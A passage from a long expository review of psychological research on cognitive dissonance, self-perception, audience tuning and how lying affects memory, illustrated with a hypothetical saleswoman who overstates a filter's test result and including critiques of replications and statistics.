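The researchers had secretly recorded the conversations to test Janis and King's explanation. Two raters who did not know how much each student had been paid judged how strongly and convincingly he had praised the tasks. The $20 students scored slightly higher on every measure, so the $1 students had not persuaded themselves by trying harder.

The $1 students' average rating of 1.35, on a scale that runs up to 5, means that they found the tasks mildly interesting, not that they believed everything they had told the young woman. Their attitude changed, but nothing suggests that their memory did, and they can hardly have forgotten that someone had hired them to say it a few minutes earlier. On the way to the interview, the experimenter had also told every student that most people found the tasks quite interesting, to make it easier for anyone who wanted to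 persuade himself.

### Doubts about the numbers

Festinger and Carlsmith excluded the data from 11 of the 71 students. Five had suspected the real purpose, three had refused the job, two had told the young woman the truth, and one had demanded her phone number so he could explain things later. Seven were in the $1 group and four in the $20 group.

Students who refused to lie, or who confessed at once, tell us little about the effects of lying. But they may also have been the students least able to see the tasks as fun, and more of them were excluded from the $1 group than from the $20 group. Festinger and Carlsmith had found a more serious form of this flaw in Kelman's study. If all 11 excluded students had rated the tasks at the control group's average of −0.45, including them would lower the $1 average from 1.35 to 0.88 and the $20 average from −0.05 to −0.12, shrinking the gap from 1.4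 points to 1.0.

Heino (2016), in *The legacy of social psychology*, checked the published statistics. With 20 students in a group, the experiment had only a 50% chance of detecting a difference of 0.64 standard deviations, which is large for social psychology. He calculated that someone who had initially given the effect a 50% chance of being real should be about 75% sure of it after seeing the result, which is modest evidence for such a famous experiment.

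Heino also found that three of the twelve averages in the table (3.08, 5.18 and −0.62) are impossible if 20 people each gave a whole number, because the average would then be a multiple of 0.05. He suspects careless reporting or wrong sample sizes. A more innocent explanation is that one student in each case gave a half-point answer, such as 3½, which would produce all three figures after rounding. The enjoyment ratings, on which the argument depends, all pass the test. Brown and Heathers, who introduced this check in *The GRIM Test* (2016), found at least one impossible average in about half of the 71 recent psychology articles to which they could apply it.

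Experiments on reward size also gave conflicting results. In 1965 Milton Rosenberg suggested that students who are offered a surprisingly large sum may think the experimenter is testing whether they can be bought, and so refuse to admit that their opinion has changed. When he had a different person measure opinions in a different place, larger payments changed opinions more than smaller ones did. Two years later Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones reported that small payments changed opinions more if students felt free to refuse, while large payments changed them more if students did not. Their study had only about ten students in each condition. After these studies, most researchers stopped varying the reward and varied freedom of choice instead.

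### Inferring one's attitude from one's behaviour

In the 1960s, Daryl Bem offered an explanation that doesn't require tension. According to his self-perception theory, people often work out their own attitudes as an outsider would, from what they did and the circumstances. An outsider who hears a man praise a task will suppose that he liked it if he was paid $1, but that he did it for the money if he was paid $20. Bem argued that the students drew the same conclusions about themselves. In 1967 he described a student's session to outsiders, and their guesses about how much the student had enjoyed the tasks followed the same pattern as the real ratings.

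Unlike the outsiders, the students had just spent an hour with the spools and pegs and should have remembered being bored. Bem and Keith McConnell answered this objection in 1970 with an experiment on 48 students. After writing an essay against their own view, these students tended to recall their earlier opinion as much like their new one. If this also happens to liars, it helps explain how someone who once knew the truth can forget it without noticing. But the students were recalling an opinion on a scale, which is harder to remember and to check than a figure printed in a report.

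Bem thought that people infer an attitude from their behaviour mainly when their inner sense of that attitude is weak. His theory therefore better fits a seller who had no firm view of the filter than one who had read a sound report on it.

### Tension, harm and self-worth

To separate the two theories, researchers had to find out whether people who argue against their own views feel tense, and whether that tension makes them change their views. In 1974 Mark Zanna and Joel Cooper gave students an inactive pill. They told some students that it would make them tense, others that it would relax them, and the rest that they would feel nothing. The students then wrote an essay in favour of banning inflammatory speakers from campus, although most of them opposed a ban.

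Among students who felt free to refuse, those who expected no side effects rated the ban at 9.1 on a 31-point scale. Those who expected the pill to make them tense rated it at only 3.4, apparently because they blamed the pill for their discomfort and saw no need to rethink the ban. Those who expected to feel relaxed rated it at 13.4, perhaps because feeling tense despite the pill suggested to them that something was badly wrong. Bem's theory cannot easily explain this, because people learn nothing from a pill's label about why they wrote an essay.

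In 1977 Russell Fazio, Zanna and Cooper proposed that the two theories apply to different cases. People infer their attitudes from their behaviour when they argue for a position close to their own, and feel dissonance when they argue for one they reject. On this account, the saleswoman might infer from claiming 65% that she believes it, but claiming 90% should make her uncomfortable.

Festinger thought that inconsistency itself made people uncomfortable, but Cooper and Fazio argued in 1984 that people feel dissonance when they hold themselves responsible for a bad result that they could have foreseen. An experiment that Cooper and Stephen Worchel ran in 1970 supports this view. It repeated the dull-task study but varied how the listener reacted, and badly paid students came to like the task only if she seemed to believe them. Students whose lie fooled nobody had done no harm, so they had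 nothing to justify. However, Eddie Harmon-Jones and colleagues found in 1996 that people who freely wrote that an unpleasant drink tasted good, and then threw the paper away, still rated the drink more favourably, so harm may add to dissonance without being necessary for it.

Claude Steele and Thomas Liu concluded in 1983 that the discomfort comes from a threat to people's sense of being good and sensible. In their study, students wrote essays in favour of higher tuition fees, and some then filled in a questionnaire about values that mattered to them personally. These students did not change their minds about fees, even though the questionnaire had done nothing to remove the inconsistency between essay and opinion. Steele and Liu reasoned that people change their attitudes to protect their sense of being good and sensible, and don't need to if they can restore it in another way. A researcher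 who asks the saleswoman to write about her values would need to choose the topic carefully, however. Hart Blanton and colleagues found in 1997 that affirming the very standard a person has just violated can increase the attitude change, so an essay on honesty might push her estimate up.

Before Steele and Liu's experiment, Greenwald and Ronis (1978) had complained in *Twenty Years of Cognitive Dissonance* that Festinger's successors had shifted the theory's subject from consistency between thoughts to self-esteem. They suggested that the newer version might be a different theory, and one older than Festinger's.

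All these experiments were small. Zanna and Cooper had 10 students in each condition, and one of Steele and Liu's studies had 6. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists 104 studies that used essays and varied freedom of choice. The typical study had 13 or 14 people in each condition, and the largest had 70. A study needs 86 per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of average size for social psychology. None of the researchers had registered their plans in advance. Studies this small will often miss real effects, so a literature in which nearly all of them succeed probably leaves out many failures. The fine distinctions between pills, harm and self-worth may reflect real differences, but they rest on very few people.

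### The replication in 39 laboratories

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) tested the standard method on a much larger scale in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*. In this method, called induced compliance, a researcher leads people to say or write something they disagree with and then measures their attitude. The replication followed a 1983 experiment by Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper, in which 30 students wrote about banning alcohol on campus. Those who freely argued for the ban changed their attitudes by 2.4 standard deviations more than those who had no choice. Pooled estimates from many such studies are much lower, at roughly 0.5 to 0.8.

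The new study involved 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. In nearly every laboratory, the topic was a rise in tuition fees. The students had five minutes to write up to three short arguments, which they thought would go to a university committee. The researchers divided them at random into three groups. One group wrote in favour of the increase after the experimenter reminded them that they were free to refuse. The experimenter simply told the second group to write the same essay. The third, also free to refuse, suggested other policies for the university to consider. Most students had given their opinion of the fee increase at least a week earlier, so the researchers could measure how much their opinions had changed.

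| Group | Felt freedom to refuse (1 to 9) | Support for the increase afterwards (1 to 9) | Change since the earlier survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose to argue for the increase | 6.50 | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Told to argue for the increase | 4.44 | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Chose to write about other policies | 6.91 | 2.14 | +0.47 |

Students who heard the reminder felt much freer, but it had no detectable effect on their attitudes. Those who chose to write the essay were 0.03 standard deviations less favourable afterwards than those who wrote it on instruction, and their change since the earlier survey was 0.02 standard deviations larger. The results are consistent with an effect of at most about a tenth of a standard deviation. Earlier researchers had often excluded students who disobeyed the essay instructions, which tends to remove the most stubborn opponents. Excluding such students here made no difference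 to the result.

Students who chose to argue for the increase ended up 0.26 standard deviations more favourable to it than those who wrote about other policies, and their attitudes had moved 0.31 standard deviations further since the earlier survey.

### Why the essay effect matters for liars

Sleegers told the Association for Psychological Science, in *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, that this second result tends to support the core of the theory. It may, but the two essays differed in topic as well as in whether they clashed with the writer's opinion. One group of students spent five minutes thinking of reasons to raise fees, while the other thought about something else. The first group may simply have persuaded themselves by coming up with those reasons, a process Janis and King proposed in the 1950s.

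The students' reports of their feelings are mixed evidence for dissonance theory. As the theory predicts, those who argued for the fee increase felt more conflicted than those who wrote about other policies, by 0.58 standard deviations, and somewhat more uncomfortable. But among the students who chose to argue for the increase, those who felt worse ended up less favourable to it. If discomfort drives attitude change, they should have ended up more favourable. This pattern does not rule dissonance out, because strong opponents of higher fees might both dislike the essay more and be less likely to change their minds.

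Whatever the cause, people can shift towards a claim just by arguing for it, even if they didn't want to believe it and someone else told them to argue for it. The debaters who argued an assigned side also had no choice, and they shifted by a similar amount. A seller whose manager orders her to say 90% may still shift towards believing it, especially if she has to find her own answers to customers' objections.

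The effect is small, though. Writing the essay shifted attitudes by about half a point on a nine-point scale, and the students still strongly opposed higher fees. The researchers measured attitudes immediately afterwards, so the shift may not have lasted. The students also weren't lying, because they believed a committee had asked for arguments on one side, and nobody needed to think they were sincere. Lying face to face might have a stronger effect, because the liar sees the person she is deceiving, or a weaker one, because a short lie needs no arguments. We can't tell which from the large modern studies, which used the essay method, or from the dull-task experiment, which was too small.

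### The dispute over free choice

Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones defended the original theory in a commentary. They pointed out that students who were told to write their essays rated their freedom at 4.44, near the middle of the scale and higher than in many earlier studies. If these students felt moderately free, they too may have experienced dissonance and changed their attitudes, which would hide the effect of choice. The Harmon-Joneses also suspected that other factors contributed to the result: the pandemic, a nervous experimenter in a training video, essays that were too long, and an unrelated task at the start that may have made the topic seem less important.

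The objection about felt freedom is the most serious. Sleegers and colleagues replied that earlier studies had succeeded despite the same problem. Of 61 earlier studies that reported felt freedom, nine found even higher ratings in the group without a choice, and researchers still interpreted the results as support for dissonance. The other objections are weaker. For example, if dissonance caused the essay's effect, students who blamed their discomfort on the pandemic should have shown no effect. If a brief unrelated task is enough to prevent dissonance, dissonance can hardly be common in daily life, where people are nearly always in the middle of something else.

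Pauer and colleagues (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the same data and found that, among students who argued for the fee increase, those who reported more freedom had moved further towards it. They took this as support for the original theory. Sleegers and colleagues answered that a student with strong views might both feel less free while writing against them and be less willing to give them up. They also noted that the relationship was reversed among students who wrote about other policies, which dissonance theory does not explain. The comparison between randomly assigned groups is better evidence here. When the experimenters raised students' sense of freedom by two points, the students' attitudes did not shift further towards the fee increase.

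The two defences are also hard to reconcile. The Harmon-Joneses' argument works best if dissonance reaches full strength once people feel moderately free. But Pauer and colleagues found that attitudes kept changing as people felt freer. If they are right, the group that felt two points freer should have changed its attitudes more.

Sleegers and his co-authors conclude that the method they tested does not reliably produce the effect of choice. They do not claim to have refuted dissonance theory, since they tested only one method, but they conclude that its supporters need to specify in advance when the method should produce the effect. Otherwise supporters can always explain a failure by pointing to some other way people might have relieved their discomfort.

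### Conscripts, fraternities and a failed prophecy

A further commentary, *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys*, collects evidence from outside the laboratory. In studies of conscription under both democratic and authoritarian governments, young men who had to serve did not come to justify it in the way one might expect if people always adapted their attitudes to their actions. But conscription is a poor test of Festinger's theory, because a man forced into the army has an excellent reason for being there. *C* is therefore large, and his attitude should change little.

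Fraternity hazing is a fairer test because students choose to join. Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills reported in 1959 that women who went through an embarrassing initiation to join a discussion group liked the group more, even though the discussion was dull. The usual explanation is that they needed to justify what they had endured. Studies that followed fraternity members over time found no greater solidarity where hazing was harsher. Fraternities differ in other ways too, but if suffering for a group strongly increased loyalty to it, members who were hazed more harshly should have shown at least slightly more solidarity.

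*When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes the most famous case of dissonance outside the laboratory. Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, predicted a great flood for December 1954 and promised her followers that flying saucers would rescue them. Neither the flood nor the saucers came. According to the book, the group became more convinced and began to seek converts, because winning others over made the belief easier to keep.

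*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) draws on archives to reach the opposite conclusion, that Martin recanted, her group broke up, and its members stopped trying to win converts. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* reports that Kelly used newspapers of the time, notes by one of the book's authors and records of the followers' later lives. He also documents ethical breaches by the researchers. Not everyone agrees that his findings overturn the wider theory, and the laboratory experiments do not depend on the book. Martin's followers also weren't liars, since they sincerely believed the prophecy before it failed. But the story can no longer serve, as it long has, as the most vivid evidence that people will defend a belief against plain facts to avoid dissonance.

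### Simulating three theories

Because human experiments had failed to distinguish between the theories, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) simulated them on a computer in *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*. A language model played the students, following reasoning steps taken from each theory. Other researchers have reported dissonance-like shifts in the language model GPT-4o itself, but here the model was only playing a role. The steps based on Festinger's theory had each simulated student look for any conflict among attitudes, beliefs and actions. Those based on Aronson's version had the student look only for threats to a view of oneself as moral and competent. Those based on Bem's theory had the student consider what kind of person they were, what kind of situation they were in, and what such a person would do there.

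In the dull-task experiment, with payments updated to $5 and $200, all three versions of the model reproduced the famous result that people paid less rate the task as more enjoyable. Average enjoyment ratings for the small and large payments were 0.92 and 0.09 in the Festinger version, 0.77 and 0.39 in the Aronson version, and 0.94 and −0.02 in the Bem version. Without a theory to follow, the model gave slightly higher ratings for the large payment.

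The simulation doesn't show which theory is right, because the researchers adjusted each version until it produced the known results. Its early failures are more informative. At first, the simulated students treated the peg task as a kind of meditation and did not find it dull. They also saw helping a stressed experimenter as reason enough to lie, whatever the pay. The size of the payment mattered only after Matyas and colleagues wrote the boredom and the value of the money into the students' memories. The real students of 1959 were also doing the experimenter a favour, and Festinger's formula provides no way to measure how much that mattered compared with a dollar.

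### What pay and choice predict for the saleswoman

Suppose a company randomly assigns new sellers a commission of $2 or $50 per filter, shows them all the laboratory report, and asks them to tell customers the figure is 90%. If the sellers feel free to refuse, Festinger's theory predicts that the $2 sellers will come to think better of the filter than the $50 sellers. Motivated reasoning predicts the opposite, because the $50 sellers have more reason to want the filter to be good. So does the evolutionary theory, because they gain more from each customer they convince. The researcher would have to count everyone assigned, including those who quit or refused to lie. More sellers will probably do so at $2, and leaving them out would overstate how much the low commission improved sellers' opinion of the filter.

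The company could also order some sellers to say 90% and leave others free to decide. Under the classic version of dissonance theory, only the free sellers should change their opinion. The multilab result suggests that the two groups will change about equally if both have to think up their own reasons for buying the filter. Sellers who read the pitch from a script should change less, as speakers who read from a script did in Janis and King's experiments. If harm matters as Cooper and Fazio thought, a seller whose customers all disbelieve the 90% figure should change less than one whose customers believe it and buy.

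The students in these experiments changed their minds about whether a task was enjoyable or a fee increase desirable, questions with no correct answer they could have read beforehand. The experiments therefore don't make it likely that the saleswoman would forget the figure in the report. Dissonance could lead her to decide that 60% is plenty for most households, but it would not by itself explain a private estimate of 75%.

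## The saying-is-believing effect: remembering one's message as the facts

The students who praised a dull task for $1 came to see it more favorably, but they presumably still remembered spending an hour with spools and pegs. In 1978 the American psychologists Tory Higgins and Steven Rholes reported that memory could change too. People who had described a man to suit a listener later misremembered what they had read about him, and their errors were slanted in the same direction as their description. Higgins and Rholes called this "saying is believing".

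### Describing Michael

Later researchers have stayed close to the original procedure. In *Audience-Tuning Effects on Memory*, Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll (2005) had students in Cologne read a short essay about Michael, supposedly a volunteer in a long research project. Its six passages describe behaviour that readers are about equally likely to judge favourably or unfavourably. For example, Michael finishes whatever he decides to do, however long it takes, and seldom changes his mind even when he should, so he could be persistent or stubborn. He also uses coupons and avoids lending money to friends, which could make him thrifty or stingy.

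Before reading, each student learned that he would have to describe Michael, without naming him, to another volunteer called Armin, who would then try to pick Michael out from a group of 30 people. Armin did not exist, but the experimenter mentioned in passing to some students that Armin knew Michael and seemed to like him, and to others that Armin knew Michael and seemed not to like him. The student wrote his description and spent ten minutes on an unrelated task. The experimenter then asked him to write out the original essay, as close to word for word as he could. Two raters who did not know what the student had heard about Armin scored both the description and the recalled essay from −5 (extremely negative) to +5 (extremely positive).

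Students usually describe Michael as persistent to a listener who likes him and as stubborn to a listener who doesn't. Psychologists call this audience tuning. This isn't necessarily lying, because both words fit the essay and the student may not think either is false. When students try to reproduce the essay from memory, they tend to write a version that is biased towards their own message. Higgins and Rholes found this even when they waited two weeks before first asking students to reproduce the essay.

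Other students read the essay, learned the listener's opinion and expected to write a message, but never wrote it. Their recall showed no slant, which suggests that students had to write the message, and not just know the listener's opinion, for their memory to change.

### Replacing the source or agreeing with the listener

Higgins and Rholes first explained the effect by supposing that people remember both the essay and their message about it, but forget the essay faster, so they rely more on the message as time passes. This is plausible on general grounds because the message is more recent, people remember their own words better than someone else's, and writing out the essay from memory is more like writing the message than like reading. If this is the whole explanation, anyone who repeats a slanted story risks remembering it as fact, whatever their reasons for telling it.

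In *Shared Reality* (2009), Echterhoff, Higgins and Levine defend a different explanation. The student can't check whether Michael is persistent or stubborn, so he settles the question by agreeing with someone who seems to know. Shared reality is the sense that one's view is valid because another person holds it too. For it to arise, the student must believe that he and Armin hold the same opinion about the same thing. He must also have come to agree because he wanted to understand Michael or feel connected to Armin. He then treats the agreed view as true and uses it to reconstruct the essay.

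The two explanations make different predictions about a student who writes a slanted message but doesn't come to feel that he and Armin agree. If the message replaces the essay, his memory should be slanted anyway.

### Feedback and group membership

Echterhoff, Higgins and Groll tested this in three experiments. In the first, with 65 students, the experimenter returned ten minutes after the message and said either that Armin had identified Michael from the description or that he had failed to. In the second, 66 students got no feedback, but Armin was either a fellow student or a trainee at a hairdressing school, a group the students felt they had little in common with. The third, with 127 students, combined the two methods. The table gives the average slant of the recalled essays.

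| Experiment | Armin | Feedback | Armin likes Michael | Armin dislikes Michael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student | Identified Michael | 0.84 | −0.63 | 1.47 |
| 1 | Student | Failed | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| 2 | Student | None | 0.91 | −0.82 | 1.73 |
| 2 | Hairdressing trainee | None | 0.75 | 0.29 | 0.46 |
| 3 | Student | Identified Michael | 1.22 | −0.72 | 1.94 |
| 3 | Student | Failed | −0.13 | −0.24 | 0.11 |
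| 3 | Hairdressing trainee | Identified Michael | 0.28 | −0.57 | 0.85 |
| 3 | Hairdressing trainee | Failed | −0.13 | −0.16 | 0.03 |

The feedback results are hard to explain if the message simply replaces the essay in memory. Students wrote their messages before they heard how Armin had done, and those who then heard that he had failed had slanted theirs about as much as the others. Yet that one remark from the experimenter almost removed the slant from their recall, so they must still have had something other than the message to draw on.

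There is a more ordinary explanation, though. If Armin knows Michael and can't recognise him from the description, the description was probably poor, so a sensible student would rely on it less whether or not he cared about agreeing with Armin. Echterhoff and colleagues reply that the failure also lowered students' trust in Armin's judgement of other people, from about 4.6 to 3.5 on a seven-point scale, whereas someone who took the failure as a correction should go on trusting him. This reply is not conclusive, because a student who thought his description was fair could reasonably blame Armin and would then have less reason to rely on Armin's opinion of Michael.

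The evidence on group membership is weaker. In the second experiment, the gap for the hairdressing trainee was too small to rule out chance, but it was about a third of a standard deviation, and 33 students could easily be too few to detect a gap of that size. Students also slanted their messages somewhat less for him than for the fellow student, although that difference may have been due to chance. In the third experiment, group membership had no clear effect on how far recall followed Armin's view. Trust was a better predictor of this. The slant of the message and the slant of the recalled essay had a correlation of 0.44 among students who trusted Armin's judgement more than the typical student did, and 0.01 among those who trusted it less.

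### Tuning for money, politeness or a superior

In 2008 Echterhoff and colleagues changed students' reasons for tuning their messages to a listener. They paid some students to write a message that matched the listener's opinion, and asked others to amuse the listener with a caricature. Both groups slanted their messages even more than students in the standard experiment, but their later recall showed no slant. The same happened when the experimenter bluntly told students to match the listener's view, and when German students wrote for a Turkish listener. Echterhoff and colleagues suggest these German students were trying to be polite or to appear unprejudiced. They were more likely than students writing for another German to report actively trying to adapt to the listener.

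Students writing for money recalled the essay in a more balanced way, but they were no better at telling their own statements from those in it. Better source monitoring, or judging where a remembered detail came from, therefore does not seem to explain the difference. These students also reproduced, if anything, slightly less of the original correctly.

Another experiment varied the listener's status. Students described an employee either to a student working temporarily at the company or to a member of its board. They slanted their messages to suit both listeners, but only those who wrote for the temporary worker later remembered the employee with the same slant. The board member knew more about assessing employees, so expertise alone does not produce the effect. Students trusted the temporary worker more and were more willing to feel close to him.

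This pattern fits poorly with the evolutionary theory. If memory changes to protect speakers from detection, it should change most when a slanted report could harm them most, but here it changed only when the listener was of equal status. Lu and Chang did report more self-deception towards high-status listeners, although their participants were hiding memorised words, not describing an employee.

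The payment result looks like Festinger and Carlsmith's, but Echterhoff and his co-authors reject dissonance as the explanation. They argue that failure feedback should increase dissonance, because a student who has distorted the facts to no purpose has more to justify. However, Cooper and Worchel's badly paid students showed much the same pattern, changing their attitude only if the listener seemed convinced. The better argument against dissonance is that students who felt they were only complying with outside demands showed about as much slant as those who did not. Students who trusted the listener showed more slant, although they had less to justify.

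Newer work suggests the two explanations of the memory bias are partly compatible. In *How interpersonal communication affects communicators' memory*, the German research group FOR 2812 reports that after tuning a message, people responded faster to traits that fitted the listener's view, and that the difference was larger in people who reported more shared reality. The message may therefore make one version of Michael easier to bring to mind, as Higgins and Rholes thought, but mainly when the writer accepts that version.

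### Cynical liars and loyal friends

If the bias requires trust in the listener and a wish to share his view, it should have little effect on a cynical liar. A man who criticizes a colleague only to please a boss who dislikes her should still remember accurately what she did. If he is talking to a friend who dislikes her, and distorts each story a little so that they can agree, he should be more likely to remember the distorted version.

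The experiments on money, caricature and status fit the first half of this inference. The closest evidence for the second half is a 2009 experiment by René Kopietz, Echterhoff and others, in which students described an incident they had witnessed to someone whose opinion of the suspects they knew. The students' memories leaned further towards the listener's opinion when he had a similar academic background and they were keener to agree with him. A witness who discusses a case with a friend may similarly go on to tell the court the version the friend preferred.

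However, other evidence suggests that a cynic who says what he is told to say may keep his opinion and still misremember the facts. In 2002 Alexander Todorov explicitly told some people to describe a person in a way that suited the audience. This instruction removed the bias from their impressions of the person but not from their memories. The 2008 experiment with a blunt instruction found no bias in memory, and it is not clear why the two studies differ.

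Distrusting the audience may protect a liar's memory from audience tuning, but she can still come to believe her claim by wanting it to be true or by thinking up arguments for it. The debaters' factual beliefs shifted even though they had no need to trust or agree with anyone in the room.

A larger gap is that these experiments don't test lying. A student who calls Michael stubborn has chosen one of two fair readings of the essay. To lie, he would have to contradict it, for instance by saying that Michael gives generously to charity after reading that Michael avoids giving. The standard experiment can't show whether he would later remember Michael as generous. He might find such a lie easier to keep separate from the facts because it plainly contradicts them.

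People's recall can shift towards an audience's opinion even when they say nothing. *Effects of communication on social knowledge* (Higgins, Echterhoff and colleagues, 2007) compared a single listener with a group of three who all held the same opinion. With one listener, recall was slanted only if people had written a message, as in the 1978 study. With three, it was slanted even if they had written nothing, and people trusted the group's judgement more. A campaign worker who repeats a rumour at a rally and later believes it may have been persuaded by the crowd, and might have come to believe it even if she had stayed silent.

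### Messages that go astray and audiences that disagree

Later experiments show that the effect depends on what people think has happened to their message. In *Adjusting shared reality* (Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins, 2013), the effect disappeared when people learned that their description had gone to the wrong person, even if that person belonged to their own group. With a listener from another group, it appeared if the listener himself told them he had identified the person described, but not if the experimenter told them. In *Shared Reality in Intergroup Communication*, Echterhoff, Kopietz and Higgins report that the effect also appeared when Germans wrote for three Turkish listeners who agreed with one another. So people can come to share the view of an outsider they would not have relied on at first.

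Speakers often tell different people different things. Pinelli, Davachi and Higgins (2022), in *Shared Reality Effects of Tuning Messages to Multiple Audiences*, had 151 students at Columbia University describe a man called James to one listener who liked him and another who did not. The students tuned each message to its listener's attitude. They then heard that one listener had identified James and the other had failed. Their recall of James was more positive when the listener who liked him had succeeded (averaging 0.66) than when the other had (−0.01), whichever message came first.

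This is a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations, compared with 1.2 to 1.4 in the corresponding conditions in Cologne. A smaller effect is unsurprising, because each student had also written a message that leaned the other way, and the essay about James included some clearly good and clearly bad behaviour. Two other findings are bigger problems for the theory. When 109 of the students recalled the essay again a week later, the effect had disappeared, although Higgins and Rholes had found it after two weeks. The slant of the message written for the successful listener also did not account for the slant in recall. Pinelli and colleagues conclude that the listener's attitude affected memory directly, which would mean that students were remembering what the listener thought more than what they had said themselves.

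Liang, Lin and Souma (2021), in *How Group Perception Affects What People Share and How People Feel*, adapted the procedure to online product reviews. In their study, 57 Japanese students read mixed reviews of a laptop and emailed a description to a group of six people who liked or disliked it. The students' impressions of the laptop followed the group's view only if the group seemed united and the students trusted it. Their memory of the reviews did not follow the group's view even then. Raters agreed less about how slanted the recalled reviews were than about how slanted the messages were, which may have hidden an effect, but the result does not support the idea that reviewers forget what they originally read.

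In a Chinese experiment, *The Influence of Communication Modality on the “Saying-Is-Believing” Effect* (2025), 70 students each described one person by typing and one face to face, to a listener who secretly worked for the researchers. The paper concludes that communicating online strengthens the memory bias when the listener is negative and weakens it when he is positive. But this conclusion is based on how far each recollection was from neutral, in either direction. With a positive listener, the average distance was 1.76 points after typing and 3.17 after talking. With a negative one, it was 2.10 and 0.78. If recollections leaned towards the listener's view in every case, as the overall averages suggest, those for positive and negative listeners were 3.86 points apart online and 3.95 face to face. Typing seems to have made recollections about 1.4 points more negative with both kinds of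 listener, without making people more or less open to the listener's influence.

The effect in that experiment is also suspiciously large. The listener's attitude explained 89% of the variation in recall that other factors did not account for, compared with 5% in the Columbia study. The recollections were even further apart than the messages that had supposedly slanted them.

### How far to trust the experiments

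The Cologne researchers expected an effect of about 1.2 standard deviations, based on earlier published studies, so they put only about 16 students in each condition. If the true effect were 0.4 standard deviations, as at Columbia, a comparison between two groups of 16 would detect it only about one time in five. Small studies that do reach significance tend to exaggerate the effect, so anyone who uses their results to plan a new study will again recruit too few people.

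The main claim is also harder to establish than the basic effect, because it requires showing that the bias is present in one condition and smaller in another. In the first two Cologne experiments, chance alone would produce differences as large as those observed about two and four times in a hundred. Two results so close to the usual cut-off of five in a hundred are weak evidence. Such results would often appear if researchers published only their successes, though they don't show that anyone did so. The feedback result is better supported, since it was clearer in the third experiment and a smaller effect appeared at Columbia. The group-membership result did not clearly reappear in the third experiment.

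Many of the experiments come from Higgins, Echterhoff and their collaborators, and most change the procedure instead of repeating an earlier study exactly. When a modified experiment fails to find the effect, as the one on laptop reviews did for memory, researchers can blame the new materials. A large repetition of the Michael experiment with the analysis fixed in advance, like the 39-laboratory study of dissonance, would be more informative than another extension. Researchers would also need to decide beforehand how to treat participants who doubt the listeners or the purpose of the study. Pinelli and her co-authors excluded 36 such people, nearly a fifth of those tested.

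Testing the theory also requires a better measure of shared reality. Pinelli and her co-authors treat slanted recall as the sign that a shared reality has formed. This makes the theory impossible to disprove, because unslanted recall would only show that no shared reality had formed. Asking people how much they trust the listener avoids this circularity, but their trust may partly result from having adopted the listener's view. The Chinese experiment used two questionnaires on shared reality, but scores on neither explained why recall differed between typing and talking.

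### Hopeful customers and a definite figure

The saleswoman adjusts her pitch to suit customers who want the filter to be good. But they know less about the filter than she does, whereas students relied on Armin because he knew Michael. She also talks to her customers to earn a commission. On the shared-reality account, she has little reason to treat their optimism as information about the filter, and fifty sales pitches might barely change her memory of the report.

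Her colleagues are a more likely source of the bias. Suppose she has lunch every day with an older seller she likes, who is convinced the filter works. She describes the report to him in a way that suits his view, and he nods. The report may well contain passages as ambiguous as those about Michael. If it says the laboratory tested the filter under demanding conditions, she might later remember this as an explanation for the low figure, or even as praise for the filter's performance.

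The 60% figure is unambiguous. In experiments by Kopietz and others, people showed the bias if they had been led to doubt their judgement of others, but not if they had been led to feel confident in it. FOR 2812 similarly predicts a smaller bias in people who are confident of a judgement they have already formed. A seller who clearly remembers a number from a sound report should therefore stick to it. But if she has half forgotten it, she may work it out from her general impression of the report, and a favourable impression could lead her to 75%.

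To test this, the researcher could ask sellers to describe the report to a trusted colleague who either admires the filter or thinks little of it, and later to write down everything they remember of the report. He should score their recall of the ambiguous passages and of the percentage separately. If only their recall of the passages shifts, audience tuning has changed how they remember the report's tone but not how they remember the fact they lied about.

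## What lying does to memory

According to the theories covered so far, a seller with no commission, no guilt and no liking for her customers has little reason to believe her own sales pitch. But telling a lie also leaves a memory, and she might later mistake it for a memory of the facts, even if she doesn't want the lie to be true.

Repeating a lie makes it come to mind easily, and people tend to trust what comes to mind easily. A liar who adds details to sound convincing also gives the lie the places, faces and feelings that real memories have. According to a framework that Marcia Johnson and colleagues published in 1993, memories have no label showing where they came from, so people have to infer their source. They usually take a memory full of sights and sounds to be something they experienced, and one with traces of thought and effort to be something they imagined. Psychologists call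 a wrong inference a source-monitoring error.

The effort of inventing a lie should protect the liar from believing it, since she is likely to remember making it up. But this protection weakens with practice. Polage (2017), in *The Effect of Telling Lies on Belief in the Truth*, cites evidence that people deliver a prepared lie faster than they tell the truth, because they are only reciting it. By her fiftieth customer, the saleswoman has dozens of memories of saying "90%" without effort and only one of deciding to say it.

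People who repeat a lie don't practise recalling the truth, and practising the lie may even suppress it. In a 1994 study by Michael Anderson and colleagues, people learned pairs such as fruit–apple, fruit–pear and drink–gin, then practised only some of them, such as fruit–apple. Later they had more trouble recalling "pear" than "gin", although they had practised neither. If this effect, called retrieval-induced forgetting, also applies to lies, each mention of the false 90% could make the true 60% slightly harder to recall. But everything people practised in that experiment was true, so it does not show that practising a known falsehood has the same effect.

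Real cases seldom show whether lying changed a person's memory. In-Mind's *Can We Believe in Our Own Lies?* discusses Binjamin Wilkomirski, whose memoir of a childhood in Nazi camps turned out to be false. When psychologists assessed him, he apparently could not distinguish truth from lie. His memory may have changed because he lied, or he may have believed the story from the start and never lied.

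### Witnesses who have to guess

Much of the evidence comes from experiments on witnesses. In 1998 Ackil and Zaragoza showed children and college students part of a film and then asked about things that were not in it. They might ask what someone had stolen when there had been no theft. Some people had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, while others answered only when they were sure. A week later, people who had been forced to guess often claimed that the film had shown details they had made up. Psychologists call making people invent answers like this forced fabrication or forced confabulation.

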